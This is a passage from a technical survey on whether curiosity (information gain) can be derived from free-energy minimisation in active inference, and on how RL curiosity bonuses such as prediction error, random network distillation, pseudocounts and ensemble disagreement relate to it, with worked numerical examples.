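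The irrelevant fact might become relevant later. Suppose that, with probability $p$, the agent will face a second task in which naming the fact earns another prize of the same size. Without having read C, it would guess correctly one time in eight, so C now has a value of $\tfrac{7}{8}p\lambda$. A Bayes-optimal agent switches from B to C if $p$ is greater than $4/7$. It can do this without curiosity, but it needs a prior over the tasks it may face. Computing information gain doesn't require this prior, which is an advantage if nobody can say what the agent will need to know.

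Kandemir and Çelikok find a version of this advantage. If an adversary chooses each new goal after seeing the agent's data, their value-based algorithm can lose reward almost in proportion to the number of episodes, because its uncertainty estimates are reliable only for goals that don't depend on those data. An agent that explores according to the square root of novelty avoids this, since novelty doesn't depend on the goal. They suggest the same applies to agents that set their own goals from experience. However, they compare novelty only with bonuses tied to a particular goal. Established RL methods that measure uncertainty about the environment without reference to any goal provide similar protection.

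## Whether the information term follows from minimizing free energy

The value of information gives a practical reason to reward information gain, since knowing more can lead to better decisions. Friston and colleagues make a stronger claim: an agent that minimizes free energy has to seek information, whatever its task. If they are right, curiosity follows from a more basic principle; otherwise, the information term is a design choice, like the bonus an RL engineer adds.

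Active inference researchers usually argue by reductio ad absurdum that an organism must expect to minimize its free energy in the future. They start from the free energy principle, Friston's thesis that any system that keeps itself in existence behaves so as to minimize its free energy. The principle also applies to an organism's beliefs about what it will do. If the organism did not expect to choose plans with low free energy, it would choose other plans and violate the principle. The argument needs a definition of a plan's future free energy, and these researchers use expected free energy. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues asked whether that is the right definition.

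### Extending free energy to future observations

When an observation $o$ has already arrived, the free energy of the agent's belief about the hidden state is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid o)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o) - \ln P(o,s)\big] = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid o)}\big[\ln P(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s \mid o)\,\|\,P(s)\big]}_{\text{complexity}}.$$

Accuracy is high if the states the agent believes in make the observation likely. Complexity measures how far the observation has moved the belief, which is the information gain. Minimizing $F$ therefore means explaining the observation while changing the belief as little as possible.

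Millidge and colleagues extend this formula to the future with two changes. They average over the observations the agent predicts under a plan, and they replace the model $P$ with the version $\tilde P$ that includes preferences. They call the result the free energy of the future (FEF):

$$\mathrm{FEF}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid a)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o,a) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big].$$

If the preferences go into the probability of observations given states, this splits in the same way as before:

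$$\mathrm{FEF}(a) = -\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o \mid s)\big] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big]\Big]}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

The information gain now has a plus sign, so an agent that minimizes the score tries to reach its goals while learning as little as possible.

The formula for EFE differs from this one in a single place. Where FEF has $\ln Q(s \mid o,a)$, the belief after the observation, EFE has $\ln Q(s \mid a)$, the belief before it. On average the difference between these two logarithms is the information gain, so

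$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = \mathrm{FEF}(a) - \text{information gain}.$$

EFE is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that epistemic value is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference, the method of finding beliefs by minimizing free energy.

However, the plus sign depends on where the preferences are placed. In the common form of EFE, they are in the observation factor, so that $\tilde P(o,s) = \tilde P(o)\,Q(s \mid o,a)$. With the same substitution and exact beliefs, FEF reduces to $-\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde P(o)]$, which is minus the pragmatic value, so the agent is indifferent to information rather than averse to it. Take the three cues from the first worked example, which are right half the time, 80% of the time and always. If the agent has no preference between the readings, all three cues have an FEF of 0.693.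 If the same flat preferences are placed in the probability of readings given states, the scores are 0.693, 0.886 and 1.386, and the agent chooses the useless cue. Extending free energy to the future doesn't make the perfect cue attractive in either case, so the main conclusion holds.

### Why the bound points the wrong way

The theory uses free energy because it is an upper bound on surprise, $-\ln P(o)$. An agent often can't compute surprise directly, but it can limit how large the surprise can be by lowering the bound. Millidge and colleagues require any extension to the future to be an upper bound too, on the expected surprise under the preferences, $-\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde P(o)]$. FEF meets this requirement.

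With exact beliefs, EFE equals the expected surprise minus the information gain. It is therefore a lower bound on the expected surprise, and minimizing it doesn't necessarily reduce that surprise. For the perfect cue, the expected surprise is 0.693 and the EFE is zero, while for the useless cue both are 0.693. The agent therefore prefers the perfect cue, for which EFE is the worse estimate of the surprise it is supposed to limit.

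With approximate beliefs, EFE also includes the divergence of the agent's belief from the exact one. EFE is then an upper bound on the expected surprise only while this error exceeds the information gain. Millidge and colleagues expect that to be rare, because perception reduces the error while the agent seeks large information gains. One could reply that the information gain eventually falls to zero, so that EFE then equals the expected surprise, and that exploring may by then have led to a better outcome. They accept this as a heuristic argument and note that RL researchers defend exploration bonuses in the same way.

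They also examine attempts to derive EFE as a proper upper bound. In one, the derivation produces the right expression inside the brackets but averages it over states and observations drawn separately, as if they were unrelated:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)\,Q(s \mid a)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid a) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big].$$

EFE averages over states and observations drawn together. Drawing them separately reverses the sign of the information term. With the preferences in the observation factor, the score is then minus the pragmatic value plus $\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s \mid a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid o,a)]\big]$, and this last term can't be negative. It adds 0.223 to the score for the 80% cue, where EFE subtracts 0.193, and it is infinite for the perfect cue.

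The gap would disappear if states and observations were independent, but then observing would teach the agent nothing about the state. It would also disappear if the agent's belief after an observation equaled its belief before it, but then the information gain would be zero. A 2019 proof by Thomas Parr, one of Friston's main collaborators, relies on this second assumption. Millidge and colleagues accept that this assumption may be defensible in continuous time, once inference has settled, but not for the step-by-step models in which researchers use EFE.

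Their result covers only models that treat each time step separately, and they suspect that a proper account of exploration needs several connected steps and a model of learning. Closed-loop reward maximization, which makes the caterpillar try the bush, is such an account. They also leave open whether a derivation exists in the continuous-time version of the theory, where the free energy principle originated.

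### Matching a preferred distribution

Millidge and colleagues propose their own starting point, that an agent should make what it predicts as similar as possible to what it prefers. They call the score the free energy of the expected future:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o,s \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o,s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(o \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\big]\Big] - \text{information gain}.$$

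In the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), the information gain has the sign that proponents want without being subtracted separately. The FEEF also becomes ordinary free energy once the observation has arrived, so it covers both perception and planning, whereas expected free energy (EFE) covers only planning. "Whence the Expected Free Energy?" therefore suggests that the free energy principle might require FEEF rather than EFE.

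Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, turn this idea into a general distinction. An agent with an evidence objective maximizes the expected log-probability of its observations under its preferences. An agent with a divergence objective matches the whole distribution:

$$\text{evidence: } \max_a\, \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big], \qquad \text{divergence: } \min_a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\big].$$

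They illustrate the difference with a preference distribution with two peaks, centred on 1 and 4. Optimizing the evidence objective concentrates all the predicted observations in a narrow spike at the distribution's highest point, while optimizing the divergence objective reproduces both peaks almost exactly.

Writing out the divergence shows where information comes in:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\big] = -H\big[Q(o \mid a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big].$$

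Minimizing it means maximizing the evidence objective plus the entropy of the predicted observations. Information gain equals this entropy minus ambiguity, which Millidge, Seth and Buckley call likelihood entropy, so

$$H\big[Q(o \mid a)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{likelihood entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big]\Big]}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

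An agent that tries to match a target distribution of observations favors varied observations. Observations can vary because the agent doesn't know the state, in which case they are informative, or because they are noisy. Minimizing divergence from the target rewards noise and information equally.

This makes matching a weaker foundation for curiosity than it first appears. The table applies the objectives to the three cues, again with no preference between the readings. With exact beliefs, FEEF and the divergence objective are equal.

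| Cue is right | Information gain | Ambiguity | Expected surprise | Divergence (FEEF) | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.500 |
| always | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The matching agent is indifferent between a perfect cue and a coin flip. It prefers either to a sign that always reads "left", which has a divergence of 0.693, but only because the sign never varies. Its score for the perfect cue includes an information gain of 0.693, but the other term in FEEF rises by the same amount. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* therefore goes too far in claiming that agents with FEEF must show the same epistemic behaviour as agents with EFE. Millidge and colleagues note that FEEF equals EFE minus the likelihood entropy and describe this entropy as an additional exploratory term, but in this example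 it cancels the agent's preference for the better cue.

An agent with an evidence objective is indifferent between the three cues because the expected surprise is the same for each, so similar caution applies to the claim by Millidge, Seth and Buckley that evidence objectives require an agent to minimize information gain. They also define both objectives over fixed sequences of actions, which leaves out the value of information to a closed-loop planner.

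The table also shows that EFE equals the matching divergence plus ambiguity. With discrete observations, ambiguity can't be negative, so EFE is an upper bound on the divergence if beliefs are exact. Millidge, Seth and Buckley write that this holds only when the information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations, but their own equation gives the opposite condition, which always holds because information gain never exceeds that entropy. The correction helps defenders of EFE, who can say that minimizing it minimizes an upper bound on a sensible objective. They would still have to justify ambiguity, which isn't part of that objective and accounts for the agent's entire preference for the perfect cue.

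That an agent should match a distribution at all is a separate assumption. Millidge, Seth and Buckley point to probability matching, which psychologists observe when people choose repeatedly between two options. If one option wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, people often choose the worse one about 10% of the time, so they win 82% of the time when they could win 90%. Millidge, Seth and Buckley argue that a divergence objective produces this behaviour, and that the extra exploration may help in a changing world. But if the person's preferences concern winning and losing, the objective produces a 90–10 split only when they prefer to win exactly 82% of the time. Someone who preferred to win 90% of the time would always choose the better option.

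### Deriving the four formulas from one definition

A derivation also has to lead to the right version of EFE. Champion and colleagues separate two distributions that many papers run together. The forecast is what the agent predicts under a plan, and the target is what it wants. If the target and the forecast agree on how states produce observations, the four published formulas line up as follows:

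$$\underbrace{\text{risk over observations} + \text{ambiguity}}_{=\; -\text{information gain} \,-\, \text{pragmatic value}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\text{risk over states} + \text{ambiguity}}_{=\; -\text{entropy of states} \,-\, \text{expected energy}}$$

The known justification comes from a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. They assume that the agent's states will follow its preferred distribution at some future time, and derive the right-hand side from this. The pragmatic-epistemic form is the left-hand side, and the plan that minimizes it may not have a low value on the right. For example, if a sensor can't distinguish a state the agent wants from one it doesn't, a plan certain to reach the first and a plan certain to reach the second have the same risk over observations and the same left-hand score, but different risks over states. The justification therefore doesn't extend to the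 formula that contains epistemic value as a separate term.

The shared assumption about how states produce observations also restricts what the agent can prefer, as in the earlier example of the sensor that is wrong one time in five. Champion and colleagues stress that programs which use only one of the formulas still work, but a problem arises when someone claims that the formulas are interchangeable.

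They also find a worse problem in some older derivations, where the target borrows two things from the agent's model: how states produce observations, and what each observation implies about the state. Writing $C$ for the preferences, Bayes' rule turns the second condition into

$$\frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(o)} = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s \mid C)}{P(o \mid C)}.$$

The factor $P(o \mid s)$ cancels, leaving $P(s)$ proportional to $P(s \mid C)$. Both are probability distributions, so they must be equal. The states the agent expects are then distributed exactly as it prefers, and it has nothing to plan for. More recent presentations avoid this problem, according to Champion and colleagues.

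All four formulas agree for any preferences if each state always produces one observation that no other state produces. Ambiguity is then zero and the two kinds of risk are equal. But the agent then sees the state directly, so it has no use for a cue about a hidden state, though it may still be uncertain about where a plan will take it. Champion and colleagues tested only two candidate definitions and left open whether a third would do better.

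### Information seeking as a prior

The most recent reply to these criticisms is in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), by Wouter Nuijten, Thijs van de Laar and Bert de Vries. They keep ordinary variational free energy and change the agent's model instead. In addition to preferences over states, they give the model three "epistemic priors", one each for plans, states, and pairs of observation and state:

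$$\pi_1(a) \propto \exp\big(H[Q(s \mid a)]\big),$$

$$\pi_2(s) \propto \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{Q(\theta \mid s)}\big[H[Q(o \mid s,\theta)]\big]\big),$$

$$\pi_3(o,s) \propto \exp\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(\theta \mid o,s)\,\|\,Q(\theta \mid s)]\big).$$

The first makes plans more probable if they could lead to many different states. The second favours states with clear observations, and the third favours observations that teach the agent about the parameters $\theta$. Free energy contains minus the logarithm of each prior, which undoes the exponential. Together with the preferences, the three logarithms add up to risk plus ambiguity minus novelty, which is EFE in one of its common forms. Nuijten and colleagues thus prove that

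$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(a)}\big[\mathrm{EFE}(a)\big] + \text{complexity} + \text{constant},$$

where complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs about the future depart from its original model.

The main step of the proposition assumes that "the epistemic priors are chosen as" these three expressions, and this choice supplies the information term. With a minus sign in the exponent of $\pi_3$, the same algebra would produce an agent that avoids learning about the parameters but still minimizes variational free energy. The priors are also unusual because they depend on $Q$, the belief that the agent is still working out, whereas a prior normally represents what the agent assumed beforehand.

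Koudahl, van de Laar and de Vries had earlier subtracted a mutual information term from the free energy of future steps, much like the subtraction that turns FEF into EFE. The 2026 construction moves this change from the objective into the model. Standard inference software can then find plans with low EFE without a special search procedure, including in environments too large for the usual active inference programs. The construction answers the complaint that planning and perception need different objectives, but it doesn't explain why an agent should have these priors.

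Experiments by Nuijten and colleagues support the view that curiosity comes from the epistemic priors. In a T-maze with a cue, the agent with these priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes. Two agents that minimized similar free energies without the priors never visited it, and found the reward about half the time. The researchers conclude that the priors are necessary and sufficient for information seeking.

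The evidence that the priors are necessary is weaker than the evidence that they are sufficient. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, a follow-up by Nuijten and de Vries, helps to show this. In its test environment, one of two places is the correct goal and a cue reveals which. The reward is 1 for reaching the correct goal, -1 for the wrong one, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. A planner without epistemic priors never checked the cue, never took the exit, and reached the correct goal 44% of the time. Since guessing earns an average reward of zero, a competent reward maximizer would have taken the exit or, better, checked the cue.

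The likely explanation is that the planner's mathematical form lets each later action depend on which goal is correct, even if the agent hasn't visited the cue. Like the QMDP approximation, this assumes that the correct goal will be known by the time it matters, so visiting the cue adds no value to the plan. Epistemic priors fix this by favoring visits to the cue for their own sake.

### Derivations from physics

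Another group of derivations starts from statistical physics. In two 2023 papers, which Champion and colleagues discuss, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues consider a physical system instead of a planning agent with a chosen objective. The system interacts with its surroundings and tends to return to a characteristic range of states, whose probabilities take the place of preferences. Friston and colleagues then ask which paths such a system is most likely to follow, and whether it looks as if it were minimizing EFE.

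Champion and colleagues describe the link as holding for systems with almost no random fluctuations, whose senses register the environment with minimal uncertainty. In these systems each state has its own observation, so the four formulas agree and ambiguity disappears. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant for describing such systems. They keep it in applications so that an agent will seek out situations with unambiguous observations, and so behave like the precise systems for which the derivation holds.

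The physics therefore yields the risk term, and a modelling decision adds the ambiguity term. In the three-cue example, risk is zero for every cue, so the cues differ only in ambiguity. The derivation doesn't apply to that example anyway, because two of the cues are noisy. Defenders can reasonably say that a precise system is a good model for a noisy one to imitate, but that claim is about what agents should be like and needs an argument separate from the physics. Champion and colleagues also point out that a system is not always in its characteristic range of states, so what it expects and what it prefers can still differ.

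These attempts derive the information term only by assuming something close to it. Millidge and colleagues assume that agents match a distribution, which also gives the agents a preference for noise. Nuijten and colleagues write the term into the priors. The physical derivation covers precise systems, and the aversion to ambiguous observations still has to be added. A better derivation may still be possible.

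### What a derivation would change

Finding a valid derivation wouldn't change which plans an agent that already minimizes EFE chooses, because its choices depend on its model, its preferences, the formula and the way it plans. It also wouldn't change the choices of an RL agent with the same information bonus, coefficient and planner. For the same reason, the failure of a derivation doesn't make EFE a bad objective, and Millidge and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't count against using it.

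Whether the information term can be derived matters more for systems that nobody has given one. If minimizing free energy implied curiosity, we could expect curiosity in every system that the free energy principle describes, including animals, and machines designed without exploration in mind. If the term is an assumption, we can't expect this and have to check whether each system has it. Designers could also leave the term out or replace it, and Millidge and colleagues encourage researchers to try other objectives within active inference.

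## Which curiosity bonuses measure the same quantity

Epistemic value has a definite formula even without a derivation, so we can compare it with the curiosity bonuses that RL engineers use. Whether they match depends on the bonus, because the term "curiosity bonus" covers several quantities that can rank the same actions in opposite orders. It also depends on the part of epistemic value. Novelty, the expected information gain about the model's fixed parameters, has a close match in RL, while salience, the expected information gain about the current hidden state, usually has none.

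### A coin and a noisy television

Let $\theta$ be the unknown parameters of an agent's model of its environment, and let $s'$ be the state that follows when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. As with hidden states, the expected information gain about $\theta$ is a difference between two entropies:

$$\mathrm{IG}(s,a) = \underbrace{H\big[P(s' \mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[P(s' \mid s,a,\theta)]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy given the parameters}}.$$

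Predictive entropy is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen. Part of it is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it, and the rest is aleatoric, or irreducible randomness. Subtracting the aleatoric part leaves the information gain. Caron and colleagues build their bonus on this identity.

Suppose the action is to toss a coin, and the unknown parameter is its bias, the probability of heads.

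| Belief about the bias | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy given the bias | Information gain | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.25 |
| Beta(10,10), probably near one half | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 | 0.25 |
| Exactly one half | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 |

An agent that starts with the belief in the first row and then sees nine heads and nine tails arrives at Beta(10,10). As with the rat's visits to the right arm of its maze, the information gain shrinks while the outcome stays just as unpredictable. The last column shows the average prediction error if heads counts as 1, tails as 0 and the agent predicts 0.5, and this error stays the same however much the agent learns.

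An agent with a bonus for prediction errors would keep watching a television showing static, because it could never predict the next picture. RL researchers call this the noisy-television problem. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that a coin flip would attract such an agent too.

Prediction error can also rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a switch always turns on a lamp and gives the other 10% to the possibility that it never does. Trying the switch has an expected squared error of 0.09 and an expected information gain of 0.325 nats. Tossing a coin known to be fair has an expected squared error of 0.25 and no information gain. A bonus for prediction error therefore favours the coin, while a bonus for information gain favours the switch.

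The difference between predictive entropy and information gain matters less when noise is equally strong everywhere. In a simple regression by Caron and colleagues, the two were high in similar regions under uniform noise. When one region was noisier than the rest, predictive entropy peaked there, but information gain stayed low because the models already had plenty of data.

### Filtering out some of the noise

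Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, try to keep the simplicity of prediction error without the attraction to noise. They give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It cannot predict where each leaf will appear in the image, so a bonus for errors in predicting pixels would keep it curious about the leaves forever, though they make no difference to it. Pathak and colleagues therefore measure the error on features of the image:

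$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the set of features that a neural network extracts from the next image, and $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the agent's prediction of those features. The network learns the features by being trained to predict the agent's action from the images before and after it. Moving leaves don't help predict the action, so this training doesn't teach the network to represent them. Pathak and colleagues also want the features to include things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as another vehicle, but it is less clear why this training would produce those features.

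The method filters noise by its source, not by whether the agent can learn from it. Suppose the agent can either toss a coin or leave it alone. A change from heads to tails shows that the agent tossed the coin, so the side facing up is a useful feature for identifying the action. The agent cannot predict how the coin will land, so it can keep earning a bonus by tossing it. A bonus for information gain about the coin's bias would fall to zero once the agent knew the bias.

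Lidayan and colleagues propose a fix that uses their potential-based bonuses. They split the bonus into a reward for exceeding the agent's model's previous best accuracy on a fixed set of transitions, and a potential based on a fixed model's error in the current state. Watching static cannot raise the accuracy forever, and the potential cannot make staying in front of the television the best policy. Because the first part rewards improvements in the model, it is closer to information gain than the original error was.

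### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues avoid predicting the environment at all. They give a neural network random weights and never train it. This target network converts each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. Another network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations that the agent has collected, and its error is the bonus:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \big\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\big\|^2.$$

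Neural networks tend to be more accurate on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error is larger for unfamiliar observations. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits by training the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Training on more examples of the other digit reduced the predictor's error on new images of that digit.

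"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in what the model has to predict, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training procedure that fails to find the best model. Only a lack of data is a reason to explore. Random network distillation removes the second and third causes, because the target $f(x)$ depends only on the observation and the predictor can have the same form as the target network.

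This bonus soon shrinks for a coin, because the coin has only two sides and the predictor learns the target's output for both. With static, almost every picture is new, so the bonus falls only to the extent that the predictor generalizes from old pictures to new ones. Pathak and colleagues raise a similar objection to bonuses for rarely visited states.

Random network distillation also measures how familiar an observation is rather than how well the agent understands the dynamics. Suppose an agent has never pulled a lever that would move it between two familiar rooms. The first pull teaches it a new transition, so novelty may be high, but the bonus is low because the agent already knows both rooms. Burda and colleagues relate this bonus, a prediction error, to uncertainty because under certain assumptions it estimates the variance among an ensemble of models. However, those models are all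 trained to predict zero everywhere, so their variance indicates where data are scarce but not what happens there.

The error shrinks as the predictor learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a drawback because the agent eventually loses its incentive to explore. It also notes that the method needs a suitable initialization of the random network. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of its typical variation, which may partly offset the shrinking. VIME rescales its bonus in a similar way. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution instead of keeping it fixed, which allows an analysis of how the bonus converges. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may be false for similar states.

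### From information gain to a visit count

If $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state, typical count bonuses are proportional to $1/N$ or $1/\sqrt N$. In a video game the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so these counts are nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace them with pseudocounts. They use a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images it has seen. If $\rho(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ now and $\rho'(x)$ is its probability after the model sees $x$ once more, the pseudocount is

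$$\hat N(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\big(1-\rho'(x)\big)}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}.$$

The pseudocount is about 1 if another viewing raises the probability from 2% to 4%, and about 20 if it raises it only to 2.1%. For a model that only records frequencies, the formula gives the ordinary count.

Pseudocounts also generalize between similar images. Bellemare and colleagues tried them on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudocount for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time. It later rose slightly even while the chicken waited at the start, because the two scenes share some features.

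Prediction gain, $\mathrm{PG}(x) = \ln\rho'(x) - \ln\rho(x)$, connects the pseudocount to information gain. Bellemare and colleagues consider a density model that averages over many candidate models, weighted by how plausible each is. If seeing $x$ never makes a candidate consider $x$ less likely, then

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) \;\le\; \mathrm{PG}(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\hat N(x)},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}(x)$ is the divergence of the updated weights from the old ones. The coin shows how far apart these quantities can be if each possible bias is a candidate model and the next toss lands heads.

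| Belief about the bias | Information gain | Prediction gain | 1/pseudocount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 0.193 | 0.288 | 1 |
| Beta(10,10) | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one half | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inverse pseudocount is four to five times the information gain in the first two rows. This ratio depends on what the agent is learning, so no single bonus coefficient can correct for it. If the agent knows that a lever always has the same effect but not what the effect is, one pull teaches it everything, yet a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ would still be 0.1 after a hundred pulls. A count-based bonus is also the same for a coin and a hundred-sided die after equally many throws. After very many throws, another throw of the die provides about 99 times as much information as another throw of the coin, because the die has 99 unknown probabilities and the coin has one.

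The theorem is also about information on how often images occur, whereas novelty can be about what actions do. A pseudocount of images can therefore miss the untried lever between two familiar rooms, but a count of state-action pairs would register it.

A count-based bonus can be a better bonus than information gain, even though it measures information gain poorly. In their experiments, Bellemare and colleagues use a bonus roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, which shrinks more slowly than information gain. They cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at a multiple of $1/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour on all but a limited number of steps. Information gain falls under this cap, so they conclude that an agent rewarded in proportion to it may explore too little. The same difference in rates led Kandemir and Çelikok to take the square root of novelty. *Count-Based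 Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) also describes the pseudocount bonus as close to prediction gain but with stronger theoretical guarantees.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, start from active inference's expected free energy and end with a count-based RL agent. They remove preferences and salience, keep novelty, and estimate it with a bonus that shrinks roughly as $1/N$, citing the inequalities above. They also considered disagreement among several value estimates, but measured it at about $10^{-7}$, which they attribute to the estimates converging because they learn from shared targets. They do not claim that the count is a tight estimate of novelty, and they add a penalty for unpredictable transitions that standard expected free energy lacks.

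### Disagreement and bonuses that fade

Engineers can approximate novelty more directly by training several models of the dynamics and measuring how much their predictions differ. Caron and colleagues show that, if $M$ equally weighted models represent the agent's belief, the expected information gain equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their predictions:

$$\mathrm{IG}(s,a) = H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P_m(s' \mid s,a)\Big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[P_m(s' \mid s,a)\big].$$

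Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats and each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. If both models predict 50%, the disagreement is zero, although the toss is just as unpredictable. This is why disagreement avoids the noisy-television problem. But an ensemble only roughly approximates a belief. With five models, the estimated information gain can't exceed $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats, and it is zero if they all make the same mistake.

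Some bonuses use the variance between the models' average predictions instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This variance also excludes noise that all the models predict, but it differs from the divergence. If two models predict the same average result but different spreads, the variance is zero and the divergence is positive.

An agent can compute the divergence before it acts because the formula does not require the actual next state. Caron and colleagues use their models to generate imagined sequences of states and rewards, add the expected information gain to the reward at each step, and train the agent's policy on these sequences.

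Caron and colleagues also prove that their bonus, the information gain from a transition, tends to zero as data accumulate, provided the agent's prior does not exclude the true dynamics and the data can distinguish them from the alternatives. The value the agent assigns to a policy then approaches what it would be without the bonus. For one class of smooth dynamics, they give a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$ after $n$ observations, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ measures smoothness. With $\alpha = 2$, halving the bonus at this rate takes 8 times as much data if there are two inputs and 64 times as much if there are eight. A bonus based on visit counts shrinks at the same rate however hard the dynamics are to learn.

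The proof assumes that the dynamics are fixed and that the agent can see the state. It therefore covers novelty in the kind of environment most RL bonuses are designed for, but not salience.

### Information about the current state

Someone who has made tea for years may have nothing left to learn about how fridges work, and a count bonus for opening one would be tiny after thousands of looks. But looking for milk still has salience whenever the fridge's contents may have changed. RL bonuses usually omit information about the current state because they treat the state as visible. An agent with only a novelty bonus can therefore stop looking for milk once it has learned how its world works, unless it plans well enough to see that looking will help it make tea.

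Salience also has a noisy-television problem. When the agent sees the state exactly, salience reduces to the entropy of the predicted state, as in Wei's analysis. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that it therefore does not vanish. If the agent's model treats the side facing up as part of the state, watching a fair coin land yields 0.693 nats of salience every time, however well the agent knows the coin's bias. A prediction-error bonus of $-\ln P(s')$ has the same average, so in this case prediction error equals, on average, a term of expected free energy.

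Novelty adds to this if the bias is unknown. An agent that considers every bias equally likely would count 0.693 nats of salience and 0.193 nats of novelty, for a total of 0.886. One toss cannot provide more than 0.693 nats about the current state and the bias together, so the sum counts some information twice.

Whether an agent that minimizes expected free energy would watch static depends on its model. If the model has a single state for "television on" and treats the changing picture as observation noise, the picture contains no information about the state. If every picture is a separate state, each one is informative. The choice of states thus has the same function as the choice of features in Pathak and colleagues' method.

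Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) turn salience into an RL bonus in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*. Their agent's neural network forms a distribution $p(z)$ over a set of internal variables before an observation and a distribution $q(z)$ afterwards. The bonus is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)]$, which measures how much the observation changed the agent's estimate. Maze walls that changed colour at random distracted agents with a prediction-error bonus, but not agents with this one.

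Tinker and colleagues explain that the network can predict the randomness, so a particular colour need not change its internal variables. The training objective, which rewards predicting the next observation while keeping $q(z)$ close to $p(z)$, suggests why. A colour that changes at every step doesn't help to predict the next observation, so storing it would only increase the divergence between the two distributions. If each colour lasted several steps, storing it would improve the predictions, and the colours might produce a curiosity bonus again.

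### When the action does not affect the information

Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, describe a widely used class of models in which epistemic value cannot guide exploration. The next state is a linear function of the current state plus normally distributed noise, and the observation is a linear function of the state plus more such noise. For a single state variable that the agent observes directly apart from the noise, the expected information gain about the state is

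$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{v}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predicted state and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the observation noise.

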